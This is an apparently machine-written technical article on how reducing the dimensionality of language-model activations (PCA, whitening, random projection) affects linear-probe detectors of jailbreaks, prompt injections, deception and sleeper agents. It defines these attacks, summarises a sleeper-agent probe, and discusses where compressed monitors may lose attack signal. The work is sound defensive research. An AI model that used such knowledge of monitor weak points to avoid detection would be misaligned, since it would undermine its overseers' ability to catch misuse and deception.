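# Reducing the dimensionality of model activations before probe-based classification, and what a detector can lose

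## Hidden states, probes and the methods that compress them

A large language model represents the text it processes as lists of numbers, typically several thousand for each word or fragment of a word. A much smaller program, called a classifier, can recover a good deal about the text from these lists. Developers use classifiers as detectors, to estimate whether a user is trying to get round the model's safety training, whether a web page contains hidden instructions, or whether the model is about to deceive someone. Many detectors first shorten each list to a few hundred or a few dozen numbers. This step is called dimensionality reduction.

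Researchers disagree about how much a detector loses when activations are compressed. Some find that it loses little accuracy and can even gain some when labelled examples are scarce. Others object that the usual method keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while signs of an attack may lie in directions in which the data vary very little. Still others would use the labels to choose which directions to keep. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well it applies to the largest commercial systems.

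### Activations and where detectors read them

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It holds one vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

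h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Its length, written d, is the same at every layer, and 4,096 is a common value in models of seven or eight billion parameters.

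A prompt of a thousand tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore produces about 32,000 activations, and a detector's designer has to decide which to use. Many detectors use a single layer, which the designer picks by trying several. Others use every layer. The Iris Cyber Probe, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), concatenates the activations from all layers and produces a new harm score after every token.

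The simplest choice of position is the last token of the prompt. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the entire prompt. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images, records this activation at each layer. The alternative is pooling, which combines the activations of many tokens into one vector, but *SALLIE* cites earlier evidence that this can dilute a sparse safety signal. Mean pooling takes the plain average of the activations. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with a learned weight for each token, so that a few telling words can count for more than the rest.

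No pooling method works best on every dataset. The research group EleutherAI compared pooling methods on two Gemma models of about two billion parameters and found that averaging activations across tokens did better than using only the last token on one collection of text-classification datasets and worse on another. The choice of which tokens to average also matters. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) noticed that 53% of the tokens in their training examples for one task were template markers, identical in both classes, and excluded them because they diluted the pooled signal.

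Pooling and dimensionality reduction both save space, but they are separate operations. Pooling combines many vectors of length d into one vector of length d, while dimensionality reduction turns a vector of length d into one of length k, where k is much smaller than d.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations while the model itself stays fixed. The commonest kind is linear. It multiplies each of the d numbers in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

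s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

A high score s counts as evidence for the property being detected, such as "this prompt is an attack". The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) can turn the score into a probability. Geometrically, the weights w form a direction in the d-dimensional space, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies.

There are two standard ways to find w. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the labels of a training set. It usually includes a ridge penalty on the squared size of the weights, which limits overfitting. The penalty also discourages the use of directions along which the activations barely vary, because such a direction needs a large weight to change the score much. The other way requires no search. It sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. Bajwa and Poesio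 tried both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

Probes began as a diagnostic tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio introduced them in 2016 to find out what information a simple classifier could recover at each layer of a frozen network, and that later researchers turned them into safety monitors. Barez and colleagues repeat a warning from the diagnostic use that a successful probe proves the information is present in the activations but doesn't prove that the model uses it. This matters less for a detector. They give the example of a probe for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger sets off a planted behaviour. Its builders used pairs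 of short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. They included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour in the data, yet the resulting direction picked out triggered inputs almost perfectly.

Some detectors use other classifiers, which are more sensitive to the number of dimensions. A nearest-neighbour detector stores labelled activations and gives a new activation the most common label among the stored activations closest to it. A Gaussian detector summarises each class by its average and its spread in every direction, and measures how far a new activation lies from each class.

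### What the detectors look for, and how to count their errors

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by putting a request for weapon-making instructions inside a role-play. A prompt injection is text that inserts instructions into a model's input so that the model follows them instead of doing what its developer or user wanted. In an indirect prompt injection, an AI agent encounters the instructions in a web page, an email or the output of a software tool while working, and the attacker never interacts with the model directly.

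A detector gives each input a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. At a given threshold, the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Recall, which many papers report, is one minus the false negative rate. If a probe scores every token, the designer also needs a rule for combining those scores into one for the whole text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the highest token score, so a harmful text is missed when none of its tokens scores above the threshold.

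Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

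The AUROC is convenient, but it can make a detector look better than it is in use. It averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed system can use only the few that produce almost no false alarms. With a million benign requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on jailbreak defences for production use, therefore sets each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, and compares attack success at that point. A small difference in AUROC can correspond to a large difference in recall at such thresholds. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) doubled a small set of spam examples by adding machine-written ones. The AUROC of their best probes rose by 0.026 on average, while recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.104.

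A probe may also reach a high AUROC by relying on cues other than the attack itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that screen an agent's tool outputs and send suspicious ones to a slower second check. On the standard evaluation, a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths, and no activations, reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. Standard probes also flagged 41 to 80% of conversations that contained no injection. The same problem affects comparisons between compressed and uncompressed probes. If both score 0.97 on a test that a classifier could pass using text length, the result is little help in judging whether compression kept the evidence of an attack.

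### Reasons for compressing

The simplest reason to compress activations is to save storage. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so an activation of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes, and a million such activations from one layer take about 8.2 gigabytes. A team that saves all 32 layers of a model to find out later which one works best needs about 262 gigabytes. If each activation is reduced to 64 numbers, the same collection takes about 4 gigabytes.

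| Quantity | 4,096 numbers per activation | 64 numbers per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for one million activations, one layer | 8.2 GB | 0.13 GB |
| Adjustable numbers in a linear probe | 4,097 | 65 |
| Free entries in a covariance matrix | 8,390,656 | 2,080 |
| Multiplications to compare one activation with 100,000 stored ones | 410 million | 6.4 million |

The last row shows why compression is attractive for nearest-neighbour detectors. *SALLIE*, which describes one such detector, cites noise reduction and faster inference as the reasons for its optional compression step.

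Compressing activations saves almost no computation when a trained linear probe is used. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe covering all 46 layers of a model with d = 4,096 takes about 377,000 operations per token. A single pass through a separate model of four billion parameters takes about 8 billion. If anything, compressing first adds computation, because projecting one activation onto 64 directions takes 64 times as many multiplications as scoring it directly. For linear probes, compression saves computation during training, when a researcher fits hundreds of them across layers, datasets and settings. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) keeps 100 numbers per activation chiefly to reduce the computation and memory its probes need.

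The third row of the table concerns the Gaussian detectors. Such a detector needs a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix is symmetric, so with d coordinates it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. The detector uses it to compute the Mahalanobis distance from a class with average μ,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

which counts a step in a direction where the class varies little as longer than the same step where it varies a lot. The formula contains the inverse of Σ, and with few examples that inverse does not exist. After subtracting their average, n examples span at most n − 1 directions. Five hundred examples of one kind of jailbreak in 4,096 dimensions leave at least 3,597 directions in which the estimated variance is exactly zero. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis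 Distance* (2026) reports the practical consequence from a related field, the recognition of requests that a chatbot does not cover. With five examples per class and 60 data points for the covariance, the method performed poorly, and the paper attributes this partly to the missing inverse.

Detector designers compress the activations first and then stabilise the covariance estimate. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reduces activations to at most 32 numbers, then fits an average and a covariance for each known source of jailbreaks, so each covariance has at most 528 free entries. It also applies shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix that always has an inverse. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector that runs while the model is writing its answer, also uses compressed activations and shrinkage, fitting one Gaussian to benign activations and one to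 malicious activations.

Scarcity of labels affects linear probes too. A hyperplane can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, so an unpenalised linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit 4,097 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. With 64 numbers, a perfect fit is guaranteed only up to 65 examples. Real safety data are often scarcer than either figure. Tyagi and Heimersheim work with one to ten positive examples because they expect a well-trained model to misbehave seldom, and a deceptive one to misbehave only when it expects to get away with it.

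Reducing dimensionality can also remove noise, meaning variation in the activations that is unrelated to the label, such as a prompt's topic, language or formatting. If much of the noise lies in the dropped directions, the probe has fewer chance correlations to fit, but this depends on the data and is not guaranteed. A ridge penalty addresses the same problem without discarding any direction completely, so a fair test of compression for noise reduction compares it with a well-tuned ridge penalty on the full-width activations.

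### Principal component analysis

The usual compression method is principal component analysis (PCA), which statisticians have used since the early twentieth century. It uses no labels. Given n activations from one layer and one reading position, PCA proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the average activation μ and subtract it from every example. This is centring.
2. Optionally, divide each of the d coordinates by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have variance 1. This is standardising.
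3. Form the d × d covariance matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the average, over all examples, of centred coordinate i times centred coordinate j. The diagonal holds the variances.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions u that satisfy Cu = λu for some number λ. Because C is symmetric they are at right angles to each other, and λ is the variance of the data along u. Sort them from the largest λ to the smallest. These are the principal components.
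5. Keep the first k and stack them as the rows of a matrix W with k rows and d columns.
6. Replace each activation h with z = W(h − μ), a vector of k numbers.

The detector applies the same μ and W to each new input, along with the same scaling if the designer standardised the data. These values should come from the training data alone, since otherwise information about the test set leaks into the detector. Software often skips the covariance matrix and computes the components from a singular value decomposition of the centred data, which gives the same directions.

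In a small example from *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, Feucht (2026) draws 800 artificial points with two coordinates and obtains variances of 0.95 and 3.43 and a covariance of −0.88. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 3.71 and 0.67. The first component points along (−0.30, 0.95), which is mostly the second coordinate, and carries 3.71/(3.71 + 0.67), or 85%, of the total variance. Keeping only this component reduces each point to one number, and no other linear reduction to one number reconstructs the points with less squared error.

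Standardising the same points changes their principal components, even though only the units have changed. Both variances become 1, the covariance becomes the correlation of −0.49, and the eigenvalues become 1.49 and 0.51. The first component now points along (−0.71, 0.71), giving both coordinates equal weight, and its share of the variance drops to 74%. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges in chemistry, shows the same effect with three variables. Doubling one of them changes the components of the covariance matrix but not those of the correlation matrix. For activations, this means that a few coordinates with very large variance will dominate the first components unless the researcher standardises. A phrase like "the top 64 components" is therefore incomplete unless the scaling is also given.

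Researchers choose k in one of three ways. Many fix a number. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* sets its limit of 32 in advance and checks afterwards that detection levels off at about that point. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses 64 for numerical stability and to make different probes comparable.

Another approach is to keep just enough components to reach a set share of explained variance, often 95%. The explained variance of the first k components is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. This rule adapts the number of components to the data, but explained variance measures only how well one could reconstruct the activations. It doesn't measure how well one could classify them, because the calculation uses no labels. A direction that holds a thousandth of the variance adds 0.1 percentage points to the total, whether it separates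 attacks from benign prompts perfectly or not at all.

The remaining method is to try several values of k and keep the one with the best score on held-out labelled data. *SALLIE* tunes the number of components this way and includes the option of no reduction. This ties the choice to the task, but it uses labelled examples that could otherwise go into training. For that reason, Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments. A validation score also reflects only the kinds of attack in the validation set.

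The number of examples limits how many components PCA can keep, whatever the selection rule. Since n centred examples span at most n − 1 directions, PCA on 200 activations yields at most 199 components with any variance, however long the activations are. If the activations have thousands of dimensions, keeping all 199 components still drops most of the space, and which part it drops depends on the 200 examples.

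A linear probe that follows PCA is still a linear probe on the original activation. If the probe has weights v in the compressed space, its score is

v·W(h − μ) + b = (Wᵀv)·h + (b − v·Wμ),

so a single vector Wᵀv of length d does the work of both steps. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* uses this identity to carry its probes back to the original space, and notes that the resulting weights are zero in every direction at right angles to the kept components. These directions form the discarded subspace. Two activations that differ only there receive exactly the same score, whatever the difference between them means. For a linear probe, then, PCA amounts to a constraint on where the weights may point. The same identity removes the extra cost of projection at the moment of use, since the detector can store Wᵀv and skip the compression.

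Related methods choose directions by different criteria from PCA's. Linear discriminant analysis uses the labels, and sparse autoencoders represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

### Whitening

PCA leaves the kept coordinates with very unequal variances. Whitening evens them out by dividing each projected coordinate by its standard deviation √λ. In Feucht's example, the first coordinate is divided by 1.93 and the second by 0.82. This turns the tilted elliptical cloud of points into a round one, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. Standardising only gives the original coordinates variance 1 and leaves the correlations between them in place.

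If the covariance matrix is C = UΛUᵀ, with the eigenvectors in the columns of U and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, then one whitening matrix is Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. Rotating whitened data leaves it white, so the same data has many whitening matrices. A popular variant, ZCA whitening, rotates back to the original axes with UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ.

Whitening changes how much each direction counts, but it does not reduce the number of dimensions. *ReMaD* (2026), which presents a method for recognising inputs unlike the training data, explains that Euclidean distance between whitened points equals Mahalanobis distance between the original points. A Gaussian detector therefore whitens implicitly. Whitening also stops a ridge penalty from putting low-variance directions at a disadvantage, since no direction has low variance after rescaling.

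Whitening scales a direction with variance 0.0001 by a factor of 100. This makes a faint but reliable trace of an attack easy to use, but if the direction carries only rounding error or the peculiarities of a small sample, the scaling turns these into large numbers. *ReMaD* builds the inverse covariance from a reduced set of eigenvectors to leave out noisy features. Combining PCA with whitening similarly discards the smallest eigenvalues before dividing by any of them. The risk is then that the discarded directions held something useful.

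### Random projection

Random projection compresses each activation h to Rh, where R is a k × d matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/k. R is not fitted to activations, so the reduction does not depend on a training set and is not biased toward directions of high variance.

The justification is a theorem from 1984, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. It concerns the distances between the points of a finite set. For n points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, a random projection will with good probability keep the squared distance between every pair of points within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε of its original value, provided that

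k ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

The formula does not include the original dimension d, so the required k is the same for activations of length 4,096 and of length 100,000. k also grows only logarithmically with the number of points. For these reasons, people associate the lemma with dramatic compression.

For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the formula can require more dimensions than they already have. The documentation for *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, the function that evaluates the formula in the Python library scikit-learn, lists 7,894 dimensions for ten thousand points at a tolerance of 10%. For a million points, it lists 11,841 dimensions at 10% and 663 at 50%. Even 300 points at 10% would need about 4,900 dimensions.

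At the sizes that detectors use, the bound gives no useful guarantee. For tolerances below 1, the denominator is at most 1/6, so k must be at least 24 ln(n). Even with a tolerance so loose that squared distances could shrink almost to zero or nearly double, k = 64 covers only up to 14 points and k = 256 about 43,000.

Random projection can still be useful, because the lemma covers the worst pair of points and a typical pair is distorted much less. With a Gaussian matrix projecting to k dimensions, the ratio of the projected to the original squared distance has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/k), which is 18% at k = 64 and 9% at k = 256. Scikit-learn's *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound for embedding with random projections* applies a sparse random matrix to 300 newsgroup documents and reports a standard deviation of 17% at 300 dimensions, 9% at 1,000 and 3% at 10,000. The lemma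 does not settle how distances between points relate to the separation between two classes.

A faster version of random projection uses a structured random matrix that takes less time to multiply. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) built it into three open chat models and fine-tuned them. Linear probes then distinguished harmful from benign prompts less accurately in the Llama 2 and Gemma models, and slightly less accurately in Qwen2. The experiment altered the models themselves, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of applying a random projection to an unaltered model's activations.

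### Plots in two dimensions

Many papers on jailbreaks include a scatter plot in which harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters. These plots reduce the activations to k = 2 dimensions with PCA, or with t-SNE or UMAP, two non-linear methods that try to keep neighbouring points close together. The plots illustrate a dataset but are poor evidence about detectors. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a visual tool for studying jailbreaks, warns that PCA and t-SNE are not guaranteed to show safety-relevant structure in two dimensions. It offers an alternative plot with the direction of a trained probe on the horizontal axis and the largest remaining component on the vertical axis. The classes are easier to see in this plot because labels were used to choose the horizontal axis.

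If a straight line separates two classes in a PCA plot, the plotted examples are also linearly separable in the full space. Overlap in the plot does not show that the classes are inseparable, because they may separate cleanly along a component that isn't plotted. Even visible clusters need care in t-SNE and UMAP plots, since both methods can stretch or shrink the gaps between groups. Standard t-SNE also has no rule for placing a new point, which a detector needs. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) fits a linear classifier to the first two principal components of activations from refusals and compliant answers, and treats the result only as directional evidence. It cautions that safety behaviour involves more than one direction, so a probe on two components may not capture all of it. Each model and test phase also has its own PCA, so the axes of one plot do not correspond to those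 of another.

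## The case for compressing before classification

Supporters of compression argue that a few dozen principal components often hold everything a probe can use, and that the remaining thousands mostly help it overfit. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* justifies its choice of 64 components on these grounds. It cites what it describes as a widely adopted view, that activations lie close to a low-dimensional surface, so a few components capture most of the variation relevant to a task.

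Training sets give another reason to expect this, because developers usually collect similar numbers of attacks and benign prompts. If two equally large classes have averages a distance g apart along some direction, the gap adds g²/4 to the variance along it. A property that shifts activations a long way therefore produces a high-variance direction in the training data, and PCA keeps that direction without using labels.

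Some properties can be detected from just the first two components of a model's activations. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, the first two components of Llama-3-8B's activations separate human-written and machine-written Wikipedia text from layer 6 onward. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied whether small models refuse or make up an answer when they cannot answer a factual question. A probe on the first two components of Qwen3-1.7B's activations, recorded just before each answer began, distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy. Always guessing "wrong answer" would have scored 73.2%.

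### Accuracy with and without compression

Three studies from 2026 report ablations of PCA, in which PCA is removed or varied to measure what it contributes. All three conclude that compression does little harm.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from information-seeking ones, using 4,997 labelled questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. Its main models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, are larger than most in this literature. For difference-of-means probes, the AUROC on the first 64 components differed from the AUROC on the full activation by less than one percentage point, across layers and for both last-token and mean-pooled activations. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so the compressed probe did about as well with less than 1% as many inputs.

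A difference-of-means probe loses little when PCA drops low-variance components. The probe weights each component by the gap g between the class averages along that component. For two classes of equal size, g²/4 cannot exceed the component's variance σ², so g is at most 2σ. The component's contribution to the score has a standard deviation of g × σ, which is therefore at most 2σ². Dropping a component with very small variance barely changes the score, even if that component separates the classes perfectly.

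The study then applied the same cut to two kinds of trained probe, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, but did not compare them with probes trained on the full activation. It argued that components after the 64th are unlikely to add useful signal, because the 64th explains well below 1% of the variance and each later one explains less. But explained variance does not measure how well a component separates the classes, and many small shares can add up. A thousand later components that each explained 0.05% of the variance would together explain half of it.

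There is direct evidence that the two kinds of probe rely on different directions. The cosine similarity between the trained probes and the difference of means was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter data and about 0.5 on the Reddit data. (A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) Kazei found a similar divergence in Qwen3-1.7B, where the trained probe was 63° from the difference between the average refusal and the average wrong answer. That difference had 96% of its length in the plane of the first two components, compared with 47% for the trained probe. An ablation on difference-of-means probes therefore cannot establish that 64 components are enough for a trained probe.

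*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* offers a more informative comparison because it trained logistic-regression probes both with and without PCA. The study took last-token activations from every layer of Llama-3-8B and used PCA to reduce them from 4,096 dimensions to 100 per layer. One version of the detector trained a separate probe for each layer and averaged their scores, while the other concatenated the compressed activations from all layers and trained a single probe on them. Both used a ridge penalty. The data came from four benchmarks with four subsets each, and each subset supplied 1,500 texts for training and 500 for testing.

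On three of the benchmarks, the layer-averaged detector scored within 0.006 AUROC of its uncompressed version on every subset. Both versions reached 1.000 on four of those twelve subsets, so those four could not show any benefit from the full activation. The concatenated detector lost slightly more AUROC. On social-media posts in English, German and Russian, the full activations gave an AUROC 0.011 to 0.017 higher.

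The fourth benchmark covers Wikipedia editing tasks and was the hardest. The layer-averaged detector obtained the following AUROCs there:

| Components per layer | First paragraph | Paragraph extension | Summary | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.776 |
| 50 | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.978 | 0.896 |
| 250 | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.906 |
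| No PCA | 0.987 | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.910 |

The study calls the improvements beyond 100 components marginal and inconsistent. This is fair for the results up to 250 components, but the full activation did better than 100 components on all four tasks, by 0.007 to 0.016. For the concatenated detector, the advantage was 0.012 to 0.031. These differences look small, but scores near the top of the scale have little room to improve. On first paragraphs, the detector with 100 components ranked 2.9% of human–machine pairs the wrong way round, compared with 1.3% for the uncompressed detector. Compression to 100 components kept most but not all of the signal on this benchmark.

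The same study tested the claim about overfitting. It trained detectors on progressively fewer labelled texts, while still fitting PCA on the full training set. PCA should be most useful here, since it can learn the main directions from all the text without labels and leave the probe only 100 weights to fit from the few labels. The compressed detectors came close to their best performance with 10 to 100 labelled examples, but so did detectors trained without PCA. The ridge penalty may have been enough to control overfitting in the uncompressed probes.

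*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a similar result with even less data. Its toxicity probes were trained on activations from Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. One principal component was too few, but accuracy was similar with five or more. The paper found no significant overfitting with many components or without PCA. With only 64 sentences, though, the test could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

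Kazei used 784 factual questions, some about events after the model's training data ended. At each layer, Kazei standardised the 2,048-dimensional activations, kept 16 components and trained a logistic-regression probe. The probes predicted several properties, including whether the answer would be correct and whether the model would refuse instead of giving a wrong answer. Kazei then repeated the procedure with 4, 8, 32, 48 and 64 components, but not with the full activation. For each property, accuracy at the best layer varied by at most five percentage points.

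Kazei argues that compression is needed because a probe with 2,048 weights would overfit badly on 784 examples, but the paper reports no test of this. The band is also wide compared with the gain from using activations. The probe for correct answers beat the best classifier based on the question alone by only 2.4 points, and the refusal probe beat its equivalent by 7.4 points. Losing four points to compression would eliminate the first gain and more than halve the second.

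A separate experiment in the same paper gives better support for the claim that 16 components suffice. Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction that makes the model begin its answer with "As", the usual opening of its refusals. This direction lay mostly outside the 16-component subspace; its cosine similarity with the subspace was at most 0.37. On its own it separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.895, but adding it to the compressed probe left the AUROC at about 0.944, so the discarded part of the direction gave the probe no new useful information. Kazei tested only one direction this way, so others in the discarded subspace could still have been useful.

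### Why low-variance directions attract large weights

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains mathematically why low-variance directions can mislead a probe. It analyses linear probes trained with squared error to predict a number, such as a person's year of birth.

Take one principal component. Let z_j be the coordinate of training example j along it, and let f_j be the value the probe should predict, with the average subtracted from both. There are n examples, and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty (not an eigenvalue, as it was in the description of PCA). Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated in the training data, so the fitting problem splits into a separate problem for each component. The weight w on this component minimises

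Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw².

At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, so

Σ z_j (w z_j − f_j) + λw = 0.

Solving for w and dividing the numerator and denominator by n gives

w = Σ z_j f_j / (Σ z_j² + λ) = cov / (σ² + λ/n).

Here cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target in the training data, and σ² is the variance of the coordinate.

Now suppose the component has nothing to do with the target. Its true covariance is zero, but a finite sample will almost never give exactly zero. The chance covariance has a typical size of σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, the probe divides this by σ², and the typical weight is

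|w| ≈ σ_f / (σ√n).

This grows without limit as σ shrinks, because the chance covariance is proportional to σ and is divided by a variance proportional to σ².

With a ridge penalty, the denominator cannot fall below λ/n, so the typical weight is at most about σσ_f√n/λ, which goes to zero as σ does. The table below gives values for 1,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 0.5, and λ = 10, so λ/n = 0.01.

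| Variance along the component | Typical chance weight, no penalty | Typical chance weight, ridge | Share of the weight that ridge keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 1.6 | 0.016 | 1% |

The formula also shows that the direction of a ridge probe approaches that of a difference-of-means probe as the penalty λ grows without limit. When λ is very large, the differences in σ² stop mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a yes-or-no label, the covariances are proportional to the gap between the class averages, which is the direction a difference-of-means probe uses. This is another way to see why PCA made so little difference to such probes in the study of rhetorical questions.

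Large chance weights harm a detector's accuracy less than their size suggests, because the score depends on the weight multiplied by the coordinate, and the coordinate is small wherever the variance is small. Without a penalty, the typical size of this product is σ_f/√n whatever the value of σ, so each irrelevant component adds about the same amount of noise to the score as long as new data resemble the training data. With 10,000 examples, a thousand irrelevant components add noise with a variance of roughly a tenth of the target's. This overfitting grows with the number of irrelevant components, which is a reason to use fewer components but not to drop the low-variance ones in particular. Large weights can do more harm if the data change, because they magnify any new variation along their directions.

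### What the Llama-2-7B experiment tested

Emneby and colleagues wanted to know whether probes find directions that the model uses. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", each about a person born in the twentieth century. At layer 8, they recorded the 4,096-dimensional activation at the last token of the name and trained probes to predict the year of birth.

To test a direction, they replaced one person's coordinate along it with a second person's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model uses the direction to represent the year of birth, its prediction should move to the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the predicted decade and the second person's true decade, so lower is better.

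The researchers compared an unpenalised probe, a ridge probe and a direction that they trained on the outcomes of the interventions themselves:

| | Unpenalised probe | Ridge probe | Direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention loss | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Variance of activations along the direction | 0.021 | 3.83 | 8.28 |
| Angle to the direction trained on interventions | 84.7° | 26.3° | 0° |

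The loss of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. The unpenalised probe's direction predicted the year of birth in its training data but had almost no effect on the model. The ridge probe came close to the direction trained on interventions, although the researchers used interventions only to choose its penalty.

For a detector, accuracy on new examples matters more than these results. The researchers held out a fifth of the data and predicted a target with a variance of 1. The unpenalised probe's squared error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The unpenalised probe clearly overfitted, and the ridge penalty largely prevented overfitting. The data are also consistent with most components carrying little signal, since the covariance with the year of birth was within three standard errors of zero for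 3,976 of the 4,096 components.

None of this shows that the signal lies in the highest-variance components. The component that PCA would rank first had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge probe's direction, yet the ridge probe gave it very little weight. Emneby and colleagues argue that chance correlations pull an unpenalised probe into low-variance directions, and they explicitly make no claim about where real signals lie.

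Finding directions that the model uses can also conflict with reading information accurately, which is what a detector needs. In their other experiment, the researchers probed a small transformer for its estimate of the hidden state of a known random process. On held-out data, the ridge probe's squared error was 0.0049, more than ten times the unpenalised probe's 0.00043. The unpenalised probe relied on directions with almost no variance, and changing the activations along them had virtually no effect on the model's output, but it was still the better choice for someone who only wanted to read the hidden state.

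An attacker might find it harder to suppress a direction that the model uses, since the attack may depend on it. That would give detector designers a reason to consider whether the model uses a direction, but Emneby and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. Their theory covers probes that predict continuous values, whereas most detectors use logistic regression.

### Ridge penalty or truncation

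The formula for w makes the difference between a ridge penalty and PCA exact. Ridge multiplies each component's unpenalised weight by

σ² / (σ² + λ/n).

This factor falls smoothly from nearly 1 for high-variance components towards 0 for low-variance ones. With PCA followed by an unpenalised probe, the factor is 1 for the components PCA keeps and 0 for those it drops.

The two methods can perform similarly. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, proved that unpenalised regression after PCA has a risk, or expected error, at most four times that of ridge regression. The factor of four follows if PCA keeps exactly the components whose variance is at least λ/n. At that point, ridge keeps half of the weight. There are two cases:

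- Above the cut, ridge keeps at least half of each weight. It therefore lets in at least a quarter of the noise variance that the truncated probe lets in.
- Below the cut, ridge removes at least half of each weight. It therefore incurs at least a quarter of the squared error that the truncated probe incurs by losing the signal there.

Truncation can even do better than ridge when the whole signal lies in a few leading components, because PCA leaves their weights at full strength while ridge shrinks them slightly. Supporters of compression have this situation in mind.

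However, the theorem does not justify a fixed choice such as 64 components, because its guarantee requires the cut to match the ridge penalty. If the best penalty for a dataset is small, the matching cut may keep thousands of components. A fourfold increase in error would also be a serious loss for a detector. Finally, the theorem applies to regression with squared error, not classification.

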